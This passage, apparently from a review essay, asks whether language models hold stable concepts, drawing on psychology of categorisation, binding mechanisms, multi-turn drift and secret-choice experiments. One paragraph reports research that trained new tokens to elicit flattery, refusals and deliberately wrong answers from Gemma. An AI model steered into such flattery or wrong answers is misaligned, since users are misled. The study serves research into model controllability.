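Neurologists use similar evidence to distinguish lost knowledge from blocked knowledge. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) compares two groups of patients. Patients with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of what things are, tend to fail on the same items across tests, and hints help them little. In patients with semantic aphasia, which follows a stroke, success on an item varies between tests, and suitable hints help considerably. GPT-4o looks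 more like the stroke patients, because its consistency varied widely between the two studies of self-agreement. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because those studies also differed in other ways, and Rogers and colleagues warn that storage and retrieval are not clearly separate in networks.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for this split in what 13 language models know. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, in at least one of two tests. It counted as known only if the model could answer all four separate questions about it, which in this example would be two about the club and two about the band. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to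 recall 26–34% when they answered without reasoning first.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A model that passed each test independently with probability 0.9 would be scored as encoding 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but knowing only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of them, even though its access to every fact was equally good. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller, but the headline figures alone cannot establish a failure of access. Two other results are more persuasive evidence of one. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Nearly all the models also did worse on questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia gave the fact, but the reversed questions were no harder than the others when the models could choose from four options, so the models could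 recognise answers they could not produce.

The relation "in front of" is closer to a concept than a fact is. Jiang and Zhai (2026) tested models on it in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using queues of 4 to 1,024 people. The prompt described each pair of neighbours in shuffled order, as in "Amy is in front of Bob", and then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% correctly with reasoning turned off and 99.9% with it set high. The prompts were identical, so the improvement did not come from an added explanation of "in front of".

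This result also bears on an objection in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025). People struggle with sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped", and linguists attribute this to limited working memory. The paper argues that nothing comparable applies to current language models, because there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. If so, the distinction between competence and performance has no clear meaning for them. But extra computation did change how GPT-5.4 handled queues. For nested sentences, Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment by Lampinen in which a few examples in the prompt brought models to human accuracy or above, even on sentences more deeply nested than those given to people. In the original comparison, the human subjects had received training but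 the models had not. A handful of examples seems too little to have taught the models the grammar.

### Rival explanations of the tarvel list

The model listed tasks that two people carry out as tarvels, when it should have listed tasks that two people approve. There are at least four other explanations for this mistake besides the sceptic's, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Pattern of errors | What should restore the right sense |
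|---|---|---|
| The model did not attend to the definition | More errors as more text follows the definition | Asking the model to find the definition before it writes the list |
| Another meaning won | Errors lean towards one more familiar idea | Wording the original definition so that it no longer suggests that idea |
| The model gave way to the user | Errors begin after the user misuses the word | Deleting the misuse and running the turn again |
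| Sampling noise | Errors vary between runs, and most runs are right | Running the turn several times and taking the majority answer |
| There was no stable concept | Errors persist across all these changes | Nothing short of supplying the answers |

The example is evidence against noise, because every item on the list fits the same wrong sense of the word. The user also used the word correctly. The remaining explanations are inattention and a competing meaning, and both may well contribute. A model that gives little weight to the definition may still respond to the phrase "two people" and fill in the most familiar thing that two people do with a task.

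A model can repeat a familiar answer even when the prompt contradicts it. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark, but nobody concludes from this that they have no concept of Moses.

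Repeating the definition on turn 12 would be a poor test, because it supplies the concept again. Asking the model to look back at the earlier definition is better. A sceptic can still reply that the model has to rebuild the meaning of "tarvel" from the conversation each time, and that a concept that needs constant rebuilding might not seem fully stable. The defender can answer that stability concerns the content of the concept. If the model rebuilds the same meaning whenever it consults the definition, then the meaning is stable, even though the model doesn't consult the definition reliably.

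### What a made-up birthday requires

Defenders of the models can argue that even when a model invents a fact, it is using concepts in place of the missing fact. DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Kalai were possible dates, and an invented paper typically has plausible authors, a title that suits their field and a believable year. On this argument, a model can make up something of the right kind only if it treats an unfamiliar person as someone with a birthday, and a birthday as a date. Grzankowski and colleagues compare some hallucinations to false memories in people. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", people often report with confidence that "sleep" was on it, an error that depends on their grasp of how the words are related.

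The sceptic will reply that word statistics alone would produce the same result, because dates follow the word "birthday" in the training text. For birthdays this is largely right. A program that followed the requested format and picked a random day from 1 to 31 and a random month from 1 to 12 would produce a real date 98% of the time, since 366 of the 372 possible combinations are real dates. Three real dates in a row are therefore almost no evidence of a concept.

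A fabricated paper is better evidence, because its parts have to fit together in a combination the model has never read. A table of which words tend to follow which would soon put a chemist's name on a title about medieval law. If the model only follows statistics, they must include statistics about fields, authors and periods, which is close to what the defender means by a concept. Grzankowski and colleagues argue more generally that explaining an output as next-token prediction need not rule out explaining it as reasoning. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic. We can't tell from the training method alone whether a model learns logic from such exercises.

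The form of a fabrication can show that a model uses some structure, but not that the structure is sound. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a language model that Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable routes, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its internal states, they found nonexistent flyovers and street connections. It also proposed impossible routes when prompts included closures and diversions. The model had something like a concept of a route, but its map was inaccurate. Separating concepts from habits of wording would require a case where the two lead to different answers. For instance, a researcher could describe an imaginary calendar with ten months of forty days and ask for the birthday of someone who lives by it. A model that has the concept of a date should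 sometimes answer with the 37th of a month, which hardly ever appears in ordinary text.

### When the excuse runs out

If a defender can blame every failure on performance, the view is impossible to refute. The distinction between performance and competence is useful only if some failures would count as gaps in competence, and Firestone gives two that do. In the first, researchers wondered whether chimpanzees fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so they raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar. In the second, nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The obvious performance explanations don't apply,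 because the shapes were simple, the networks had both possible answers available, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. Firestone therefore concludes that the networks lacked the ability.

It would count against the defenders of language models if a model kept failing under every favourable condition, with ample reasoning, a short text, plain wording and no pressure from the user. The same would be true if it succeeded only when the prompt supplied the answer, as when it lists the tarvels correctly only after the user has marked them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that researchers should not ignore people's slips while counting those of models. To count both, they need to test people under matching conditions, which the potemkin study did not do.

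Some existing results come close to the first kind. DeepSeek-R1 made its many editing errors in that study after writing out its reasoning, so a lack of reasoning steps probably doesn't explain them. Jiang and Zhai also replaced familiar relations with made-up words. Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model, handled invented comparatives, the counterparts of words like "taller", with 87.1% accuracy. With invented words for directions, accuracy on reworded prompts was only 54.6%, and no model they tested gave consistent answers much more often than chance, although the prompt explained how the two opposite words were related. This is close to the tarvel case, since the models were given the rule and could not apply it. But the models answered with reasoning turned off, and turning it on had raised GPT-5.4's score on ordinary words from 77.1% to 99.9%. If the models still failed on invented words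 with reasoning turned on, the defender would have few other explanations left.

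## The view that stability is a matter of degree, in people and in models

Step 1 of the sceptic's argument allows a system with a stable concept to make some errors, but doesn't specify how many. A third group thinks that most of the dispute depends on that number. In this group's view, nothing has perfectly stable concepts, so it is better to ask how stable a concept is, in what respect and over what range, than to ask whether a model has perfectly stable ones. For example, someone may always count a chair as furniture, change their answer about a rug, and disagree with a neighbour about what makes a good chair. The evidence comes mainly from experiments in which psychologists asked people the same question twice.

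### How consistent people are

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 students decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The students repeated the task weeks later. They were consistent about typical members, such as chairs as furniture, and about unrelated items, such as cucumbers as furniture. On borderline items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers, up to 22% of the time according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

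People can change their answer to a question about a concept without the concept itself changing. In *The construction of categorization judgments*, Koriat and Sorka (2015) propose that people decide whether something belongs to a category by drawing a few clues from a large pool in memory and going with the majority. Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit, for example, might picture it next to an apple and lean towards no, think of a green prune and lean towards yes, then remember that nobody puts olives in fruit salad. The pool, which people of similar background mostly share, can stay the same while the clues a person draws from it differ from day to day.

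In a simplified version of their model, a person draws seven clues at random, or fewer if three in a row agree. Let *p* be the share of clues in the pool that favour "yes". If we ignore the rule about stopping early, the probability of answering "yes" is

P = the sum, for k from 4 to 7, of C(7, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ,

and two independent judgements will differ with probability 2P(1 − P). With *p* = 0.7, P is about 0.87 and the answers differ 22% of the time. (The match with the textbook's figure is a coincidence, since 0.7 is only an example.) With *p* = 0.95, they differ less than once in 2,000 times. The same unchanging store of knowledge would thus give firm answers about chairs and wavering ones about olives.

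Koriat and Sorka tested the model by measuring confidence and speed. People were quicker and more confident when they gave the answer that most others gave, and also when they gave the answer that they themselves chose most often over repeated trials. The model predicts this, because a sample that goes against the pool will usually do so by a narrow majority.

In *The Instability of Graded Structure* (1987), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied judgements of typicality, such as how good an example of a bird a robin is. *Barsalou* (2012), a blog post that summarises this chapter, gives the main figures. People's judgements correlated with their own earlier ones at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after a week or more, where 1 would be a perfect match. Between different people, the correlation was only about 0.50. Earlier researchers had reported 0.90, but they had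 compared group averages, which hides differences between individuals. Someone can rate a robin a slightly better example of a bird on Monday than on Friday without doubting on either day that it is a bird, so these figures are weaker evidence about category membership than they may seem.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person compared 36 pairs with a single target and saw every pair twice. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and 86% of the answers stayed the same when the questions were repeated. Each experiment repeated its own questions, so these figures measure stability over a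 much shorter time than McCloskey and Glucksberg's.

People differed from each other much more than from themselves. Marti and colleagues grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method that allows for the 12% of answers that changed. In samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each concept of a politician. The participants were largely unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them across most of the range of actual agreement.

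Marti and colleagues also put average agreement between people at 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%. This figure is harder to interpret, because 33% cannot be a simple rate of matching answers. On a question with two options, two people picked at random from a large group will agree at least half the time on average, however opinion divides. The grouping does not depend on this figure. However, the method groups patterns of similarity judgements, and people can disagree about whether finches are more like whales or penguins while agreeing perfectly about which birds are finches.

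### Is there a fixed core?

Barsalou concluded that concepts are "temporary constructs in working memory that are tailored to current situations". He had earlier described ad hoc categories, such as things to do on a holiday in Beijing, which people make up to serve a goal. These categories have better and worse examples, as familiar ones do. In *All concepts are ad hoc concepts* (2015), Casasanto and Lupyan extended the idea to every concept. As Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek explain this view in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (2026), people put together even the concept of a bird differently when they think about pets, flight or what to eat.

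Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment on time that seems to support this. English speakers talk about duration as length, as in "a long night", while Greek speakers tend to talk about it as quantity. When people estimated how long something on a screen had lasted, the length of a growing line misled English speakers and the fullness of a container misled Greek speakers. After English speakers learned to use the Greek type of metaphor, the container misled them too.

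Critics such as Steven Pinker argue that such effects are superficial because they leave the underlying concept unchanged. Athanasopoulos and colleagues reply that this criticism assumes there is a fixed underlying concept, which is the point in dispute. The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because English speakers who kept their old concept of duration and learned a new way of estimating it would have made the same errors.

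The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that concepts have a fixed core. In *Précis of Doing without Concepts* (2010), he defines a concept as a body of information in long-term memory that people use by default when they categorise, reason or understand sentences. People first retrieve this default information and then adapt it to the situation, adding other knowledge if necessary. For example, people who read that a cheetah can outrun a man agree at once, without thinking of newborn or arthritic cheetahs. Machery predicts that people in a hurry will also reject the sentence "A man can outrun a cheetah", although with more time they could imagine a three-legged cheetah that a man could outrun.

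One of Barsalou's own experiments is better evidence for the core than this prediction. Participants read about a thing and then had to confirm that it had a certain property. They confirmed that skunks stink about as quickly after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighbourhood. But they were slower to confirm that one can walk on a roof after reading about a roof being renovated than after reading about one that creaked under a repairman. Some information about a thing therefore seems to come to mind whatever the context, while other information comes only when the context suggests it.

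Machery also argues that Barsalou's own correlations count against his view. If people built their concepts from scratch each time, their judgements should vary enormously, but a correlation of 0.8 is fairly high, and ratings of very typical and very untypical items hardly changed. Marti and colleagues likewise say that their results do not support the claim that every use of a concept is distinct. This is evidence that concepts have some stable content, but it cannot show how much, and a milder version of the ad hoc view could accept a small stable core.

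A further requirement, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that different people must be able to share a concept. Otherwise two people who knew different things about finches could not disagree about finches, since each would be talking about something else. If a concept is the information a person uses by default, the variety that Marti and colleagues found suggests that most pairs of people don't share the concept of a politician they both recognise. Machery doubts that psychology needs a rule for when two people have the same concept, because such a rule would not help psychologists explain anything. In a conversation with a chatbot, however, sharing matters a great deal, because a model that used "tarvel" consistently but in its own sense would not help a user who had defined it differently.

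In a language model, the ad hoc view and the default view are easy to combine. The weights stay fixed, much like Machery's default knowledge, while the model computes new activations for "bird" in every text, much as Casasanto and Lupyan would expect. The two sides could agree on every weight and activation and still disagree about which to call the concept. "Tarvel" is different because only the conversation defines it. Its human counterpart is a category like "things to do in Beijing." None of the experiments above measured how long people keep to a newly learned word's definition, so they provide no human baseline for the tarvel list.

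### What doctors infer from confabulation

People also invent things with confidence, most strikingly after some kinds of brain damage. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which typically follows years of heavy drinking, may recount events that never took place. They often stand by the story even when shown evidence against it. Their accounts are usually coherent and tend to draw on things that happened to them.

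The leading theories attribute these patients' errors to faults in how they retrieve and check memories, and doctors do not generally conclude that the patients have lost their concepts. A patient may be unable to place events in time, for instance, or may mistake something imagined for something remembered. Korsakoff's patients tend to confabulate about episodes in their own lives rather than about general knowledge, especially when the right answer would be "I don't know". Someone who invents a visit from a brother must still know what a brother is. Semantic dementia, by contrast, does destroy such knowledge.

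Confident invention is therefore poor evidence of missing concepts, in a patient or in a model. But the comparison does not show that models have the concepts, because doctors know that a patient had them before the illness, and no one has such a record for a model. The inventions also differ, since patients mostly make up episodes from their own past, whereas models make up other people's birthdays and dissertations.

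Healthy people can be confident and wrong too. Koriat and Sorka review earlier experiments with general-knowledge questions, some of which most people got wrong. On those questions, the more confident people were, the less likely they were to be right, because confidence rose with how common an answer was, whether or not it was true. A model that repeats a popular misconception resembles these people. DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different birthdays for Kalai, resembles them less closely. On Koriat and Sorka's account, a person whose clues pointed to different answers would feel unsure, yet the model gave a date each time.

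### How much the comparison excuses

A test of perfect consistency is too strict for models if people fail it. In Marti and colleagues' experiment, people repeated their answers 88% of the time, which is about what we would expect if each person gave their usual answer with a probability of 0.94. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's repeated tests, models gave their usual result 92% of the time, though in many cases that result was a contradiction. The tasks are too different to rank people against models, but these figures give no reason to think that models change their answers much more than people do when asked the same question again.

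Calling this a lower degree of stability explains nothing by itself. According to the blog post on Barsalou's chapter, his theory is weak because it is consistent with almost any behaviour. A view on which everything is more or less stable runs the same risk unless it predicts where failures will occur. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students wavered over bookends but not over chairs. But GPT-4o's failed rhyme was a clear case, for which Koriat and Sorka's model would predict almost no errors.

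People do sometimes fail on clear cases, though. Gary Lupyan's *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that educated adults often don't count scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, as triangles, and that some classify 798 as an odd number. They make these mistakes without time pressure, and even when they can state the full definition. Barncard (2013) notes in a university news article that nearly all adults, including Lupyan's participants, know that only the last digit determines whether a number is even. Mancoridis and colleagues thought no human would state a definition correctly but misapply it in this way. Lupyan's results refute that claim, but leave open whether people do this nearly as often as models.

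Lupyan's participants also made mistakes that depended on how closely an example resembled a typical case. A sizeable minority thought that 400 is more even than 798, which begins with two odd digits, or that an equilateral triangle is the best triangle of all, since a scalene one looks unlike most triangles in textbooks. Researchers could test a model for the same pattern by having it sort several hundred triangles. If it rejected equilateral triangles as often as scalene ones, its errors would not be the human kind.

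The results so far are mixed. DeepSeek-R1's classification errors clustered on the psychological biases, as one would expect of fuzzy concepts, but when Gemini 2.0 failed to generate examples from game theory, the cases were clear.

Another difference may be that people notice and repair their contradictions. Machery offers a rule for testing this. Two pieces of information belong to different concepts if they lead to conflicting judgements and the thinker treats both judgements as equally authoritative. For example, someone may expect grandmothers to have grey hair and also know that a grandmother is a parent's mother. When they meet a young-looking grandmother, they let the second belief overrule the first, so both beliefs can belong to one concept.

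Machery's rule applies to a model that defines a haiku as 5-7-5 and then accepts a 5-8-5 poem. A researcher can show the model its definition and the poem together. If it withdraws its verdict on the poem, it probably has one concept that it applied carelessly. If it keeps both the definition and the verdict, it has two concepts by the rule. The researcher should also challenge some correct verdicts, because a model that withdraws those too is only agreeing with the challenger. GPT-4o seemed to recognise its failed rhyme only after someone asked about it, but that recognition still suggests that it had one concept of rhyme.

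Readers of Wentworth's post doubted that people are much better at noticing inconsistencies in their own thinking. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours assuming that a unit of food was worth about as much as a unit of industry, and that a 10% bonus to either was worth about the same. At normal levels of production, the industry bonus came to about five units and the food bonus to about half a unit, so the assumptions could not both be true. Another described a three-year-old who spoke beautifully but asked, right after a five-hour flight, whether they were close to her parent's workplace, which was normally an hour away by train. A third agreed that people who discover a gap in their understanding during a conversation may go back over their earlier claims, and that language models seem to struggle with this, but called that difficulty a different problem from not understanding.

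These anecdotes show only that people can be slow to notice. One reader suggested a better test: mix up the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names, and ask a model to sort them back into two proofs. To succeed, the model would have to keep two meanings of *x* apart. Mathematicians could take the same test, which would provide the human baseline the argument lacks.

People and models differ more clearly in what happens after a repair. A reader who replied to the story about the strategy game asked whether its author had at least tried not to make the same mistake the next day. A person can do that, but a correction does not carry over to a model's next conversation unless the software saves a note of it. However, a model's fixed weights do not drift as the judgements of Barsalou's participants did, so over weeks its concept of furniture may well be steadier than a person's.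 Within one long conversation, a person may have the advantage, because someone who has learned what a tarvel is does not have to find the definition in a transcript every time the word comes up.

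## Why terms and choices made in a conversation fail to hold

A model has to find the definition of "tarvel" in the transcript every time it uses the word. When its list of tarvels on turn 12 is wrong, the model may never have linked the word to its definition, in which case it did not have the concept even briefly. Or the link may have been there in the activations, but the model failed to retrieve it. Researchers can investigate this by finding such a link, changing it, and seeing whether the answers change.

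A chatbot can also be inconsistent about something that was never written in the conversation. For example, if a user asks it to think of a number and keep it secret, the number may seem to change from one question to the next. The transcript contains no number to retrieve, so this failure needs a different explanation.

### How a model finds a definition again

Attention works rather like a search. For each token, the model computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every earlier token, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best. In the sentence "A tarvel is a task that two people must approve before it begins", the vector for "tarvel" cannot contain the definition, which comes later. But the vectors for "task" and "approve" can include the information that they belong with "tarvel", so the search can find them when the word appears again on turn 12.

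If a conversation defines several terms, the model must also keep track of which definition goes with which term. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts. One of them places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model then has to answer which city Bob lives in. The weights can supply the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but they can't supply the link between Bob and Thailand, which exists only in this text. That link has to be in the activations. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model handles it in four steps:

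1. It gives each pair an abstract label, which does not depend on the particular name or country.
2. It adds the pair's label to the vector for the name.
3. It adds the matching label to the vector for the country.
4. When a question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose label matches Bob's.

The vector for a name *e* in pair *k* is f_E(e) + b_E(k), and the vector for a country *a* in the same pair is f_A(a) + b_A(k). The f terms encode the name or country, and the b terms encode which pair it belongs to.

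If this is right, changing only the labels should make the model swap Alice's and Bob's countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many texts, then used it to swap the countries' labels inside LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. Measured against the original text, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. When they also swapped the names' labels, so that the pairs matched again, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

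This is the kind of evidence the causal test of stability requires, because changing the activation pattern that encoded the pairing changed the answers as predicted. At least in short texts, then, a model represents something it has just read and uses that representation to answer.

This result concerns a simpler case than a definition, since a country is a single word and the definition of a tarvel is a rule with several parts. Feng and Steinhardt found the labels in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, but they also found a question-answering task in which a model used a different method.

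### When the search goes wrong

The texts in that study contained only a few pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on lists of up to 20 pairs. Earlier work had suggested that models retrieve a pairing by its position in the list. To answer what Ann loves, for example, a model would find that Ann is in the second clause and return the thing loved in that clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use two other methods. In the lexical method, the model finds the clause that contains "Ann" and returns the word paired with her name. In the reflexive method, it follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

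Normally all three methods give the same answer, so the researchers built pairs of texts on which they would disagree:

- *Text 1:* Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- *Text 2:* Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran the model on both texts and copied the activations of the last token from the second run into the first. If those activations encoded "second clause", the model should answer "jam", which is in the second clause of Text 1. If they encoded "Ann", it should answer "ale". If they were a pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie".

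Position settled the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of a list of 20. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring clauses, as if the model knew roughly where to look. The other two methods gave sharper signals and made up for much of this vagueness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the score of the *i*-th clause:

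Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

Here N is a bell curve centred on the position i_P and widest around the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single clause, i_L for the lexical method and i_R for the reflexive one. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 against the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The position term alone scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every clause as equally likely (0.50).

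The researchers then put filler sentences between the clauses. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text.

These results favour the models' defenders on this point, because the model still represents the pairing, even though its signal becomes too vague to pick out one clause. They also imply that if a user defined eight terms in a row and "tarvel" was the fourth, a model that tracks position imprecisely might apply the third or fifth definition.

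The tarvel list does not look like that mistake, because no other term in the conversation meant a task that two people carry out together. The model might instead have retrieved only part of the definition, recovering "two people" but losing "approve". This is a guess, since the experiments measured the retrieval of single words, not parts of a rule. A researcher could test it by copying in the activations for "approve" from a shorter conversation and checking whether the list improved.

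### Learning a new word

Finding a definition helps only if the model can apply it. New words coined by real communities can test this, because a model cannot have seen a word that appeared after its training data ended. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 dated Korean coinages and tested 21 models on them. The 13 commercial models defined 34.7% of the words from before their training cutoff and 11.1% of the later ones. When given one sentence that used the word, they defined 51.7% and 31.2% respectively.

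The models did much better when they chose one of four words to fill a gap in a sentence. For words from after their cutoff, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wrong options included a near-synonym that clashed with the context, so a vague sense of the topic would often not have been enough. A model can therefore infer enough about a word from its context to recognise where it belongs without being able to define it. Kim and colleagues point out that people also learn much of their vocabulary from context.

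Another of their tests suggests that a model can keep its old reading of a word even when given a new definition. The models had to say how a word was formed, choosing one of five methods or "not decomposable". For example, one Korean word for a sudden awkward silence takes a syllable from each of three longer words. When given a correct definition, the commercial models improved from 48.5% to 59.3% on words from after their cutoff, but only from 53.9% to 57.2% on earlier words. Kim and colleagues conclude that the definition does not override a model's existing analysis of a familiar word.

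The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly, though it is plausible. Words from before the cutoff are not necessarily familiar to these models, which could define only about a third of them. The two groups also contain different words, and the definitions in one group may reveal more about how its words were formed. Finally, the test was about how words are formed, so a model could fail it and still use a word correctly.

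If a word's usual meaning is hard to override, a user who gives a special meaning to "sprint" or "blocker" should have more trouble than one who invents "tarvel". Researchers could easily check this by giving a familiar word and an invented one the same definition, then counting the errors as the conversation gets longer.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only the vector the model starts with when it reads each word. For one word, every training example consisted of the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and a one-sentence answer. Gemma normally wrote about 43 sentences. With the new word in the request, it closed 98% of the gap between that length and the length of the training answers. Across seven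 such words, which stood for things like flattery, refusals and wrong answers, the average was 92%.

A single vector can do this only if the rest of the model can already write short or flattering answers. The new word gives access to the concept of flattery more than it contains it. A comparison with ordinary prompting supports this reading. When given ten examples in the prompt instead, Gemma did far worse, although the same prompt worked quite well with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma could therefore produce the behaviour but was poor at working out from the examples that the word called for it.

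The model could also describe the new words, though its training included no descriptions of them. Hewitt and colleagues checked these descriptions by putting them into the prompt in place of the words. On average, the descriptions produced 83% of the intended change, so the model's explanation of a word mostly matched its use of the word. The models in the potemkin study often lacked this agreement between defining a concept and applying it.

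However, some of the descriptions would mislead a human reader. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's replies from about 43 sentences to 16, and it cut the median length of replies from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The two models seem to share a use of "lack" that no English speaker would expect. Evidently, a concept can be consistent within a model, and even between models, but still differ from the user's.

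These experiments used concepts already familiar to Gemma, brevity and flattery, so they do not show that a model can learn an unfamiliar concept like "tarvel" from a definition. The training also used 2,100 examples for each word, whereas a user who defines a word in a conversation gives at most one.

### Getting lost over many turns

In most conversations, a user asks for something, looks at the result, and then adds requirements they forgot to mention. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this with 15 models and six kinds of task, comparing a complete instruction given in one message with an incomplete one that the user filled in over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was spread over several turns.

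Most of this loss was in reliability, meaning that results varied much more between runs. Only a small part was in what Laban and Hayashi call aptitude, roughly how well a model does at its best. The models could often still do the task, but success depended more on luck. They also found that when a model takes a wrong turn in such a conversation, it does not recover.

A likely reason is that the model's early guesses stay in the context. If it assumes something on turn 2 and the user contradicts it on turn 4, the transcript contains both claims, and the model has to retrieve the right one. A user's false correction causes a similar problem. In the tarvel conversation, an unnoticed misuse by the model on turn 8 could have led to the bad list on turn 12.

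Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the diagnosis of unreliability. They argue that the model's capability is intact but that it misreads what the user intends. They report that a method designed to correct this misreading recovers much of the lost performance across a range of models. The dispute makes little difference to whether models have stable concepts, because neither side attributes the loss to missing knowledge. If better handling of the conversation restores performance, the model already had the ability.

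The tasks tested whether a model could satisfy requirements that arrived gradually, not whether a defined term kept its meaning, so they are only indirect evidence about "tarvel". The models in the 2025 study are also no longer current. But Anthropic's warning to developers about long texts indicates that larger contexts have not removed the underlying difficulty.

### The secret that keeps changing

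Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, studied what happens when a model has to remember a choice that isn't written down. They gave a model a list of ten items and told it to pick one secretly. The items were numbers between 0 and 99 in one version of the game and various things, such as a panda, in the other. A second model then tried to identify the chosen item by asking yes-or-no questions.

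After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had picked. The real game continued without that exchange, so the model never saw its earlier answers. The drift rate is the number of times the named item changed, divided by the number of turns.

| Model | Drift with numbers | Drift with things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
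| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

In almost every game, the model named a different item at least once. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the software allowed it, so random sampling does not explain this. Reasoning did not reliably help. The problem went away when the context stated which item the model had selected.

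A model that named one of the ten items at random each time would have a drift rate of about 90%, at least before the questions had ruled any items out. Most of the rates are far lower, so the models usually favoured the same item from one turn to the next, although they did not keep to it for the whole game.

Luo and colleagues also tried to remove the drift through training. They penalised Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, whenever its probabilities for the ten items moved away from those it had given when first asked. Its drift rate fell from 36.8% to 14.0%, but all of its games still contained contradictory answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on games without contradictions reduced the share of contradictory games from 100% to 14%, but lowered the drift rate only to 31.6%.

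If the model had used one stored choice both to answer the yes-or-no questions and to name the item, making that choice steadier should have made its answers more consistent. The penalty seems to have taught the model to keep naming the same item, but not to base its other answers on that choice.

### Was there a choice at all?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, had already argued that a model playing twenty questions does not pick an object at the start. If so, there was no secret to change. The model produces each answer to fit the answers before it. Many objects remain possible as the game goes on, and each new answer rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues describe these objects as being "in superposition", but they take no position on whether the model represents them internally.

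Shanahan and colleagues suggest a simple test. At the end of the game, the user asks the model to name the object, then regenerates that reply. If the model had settled on an object earlier, the second reply should name the same one. They expect it to sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

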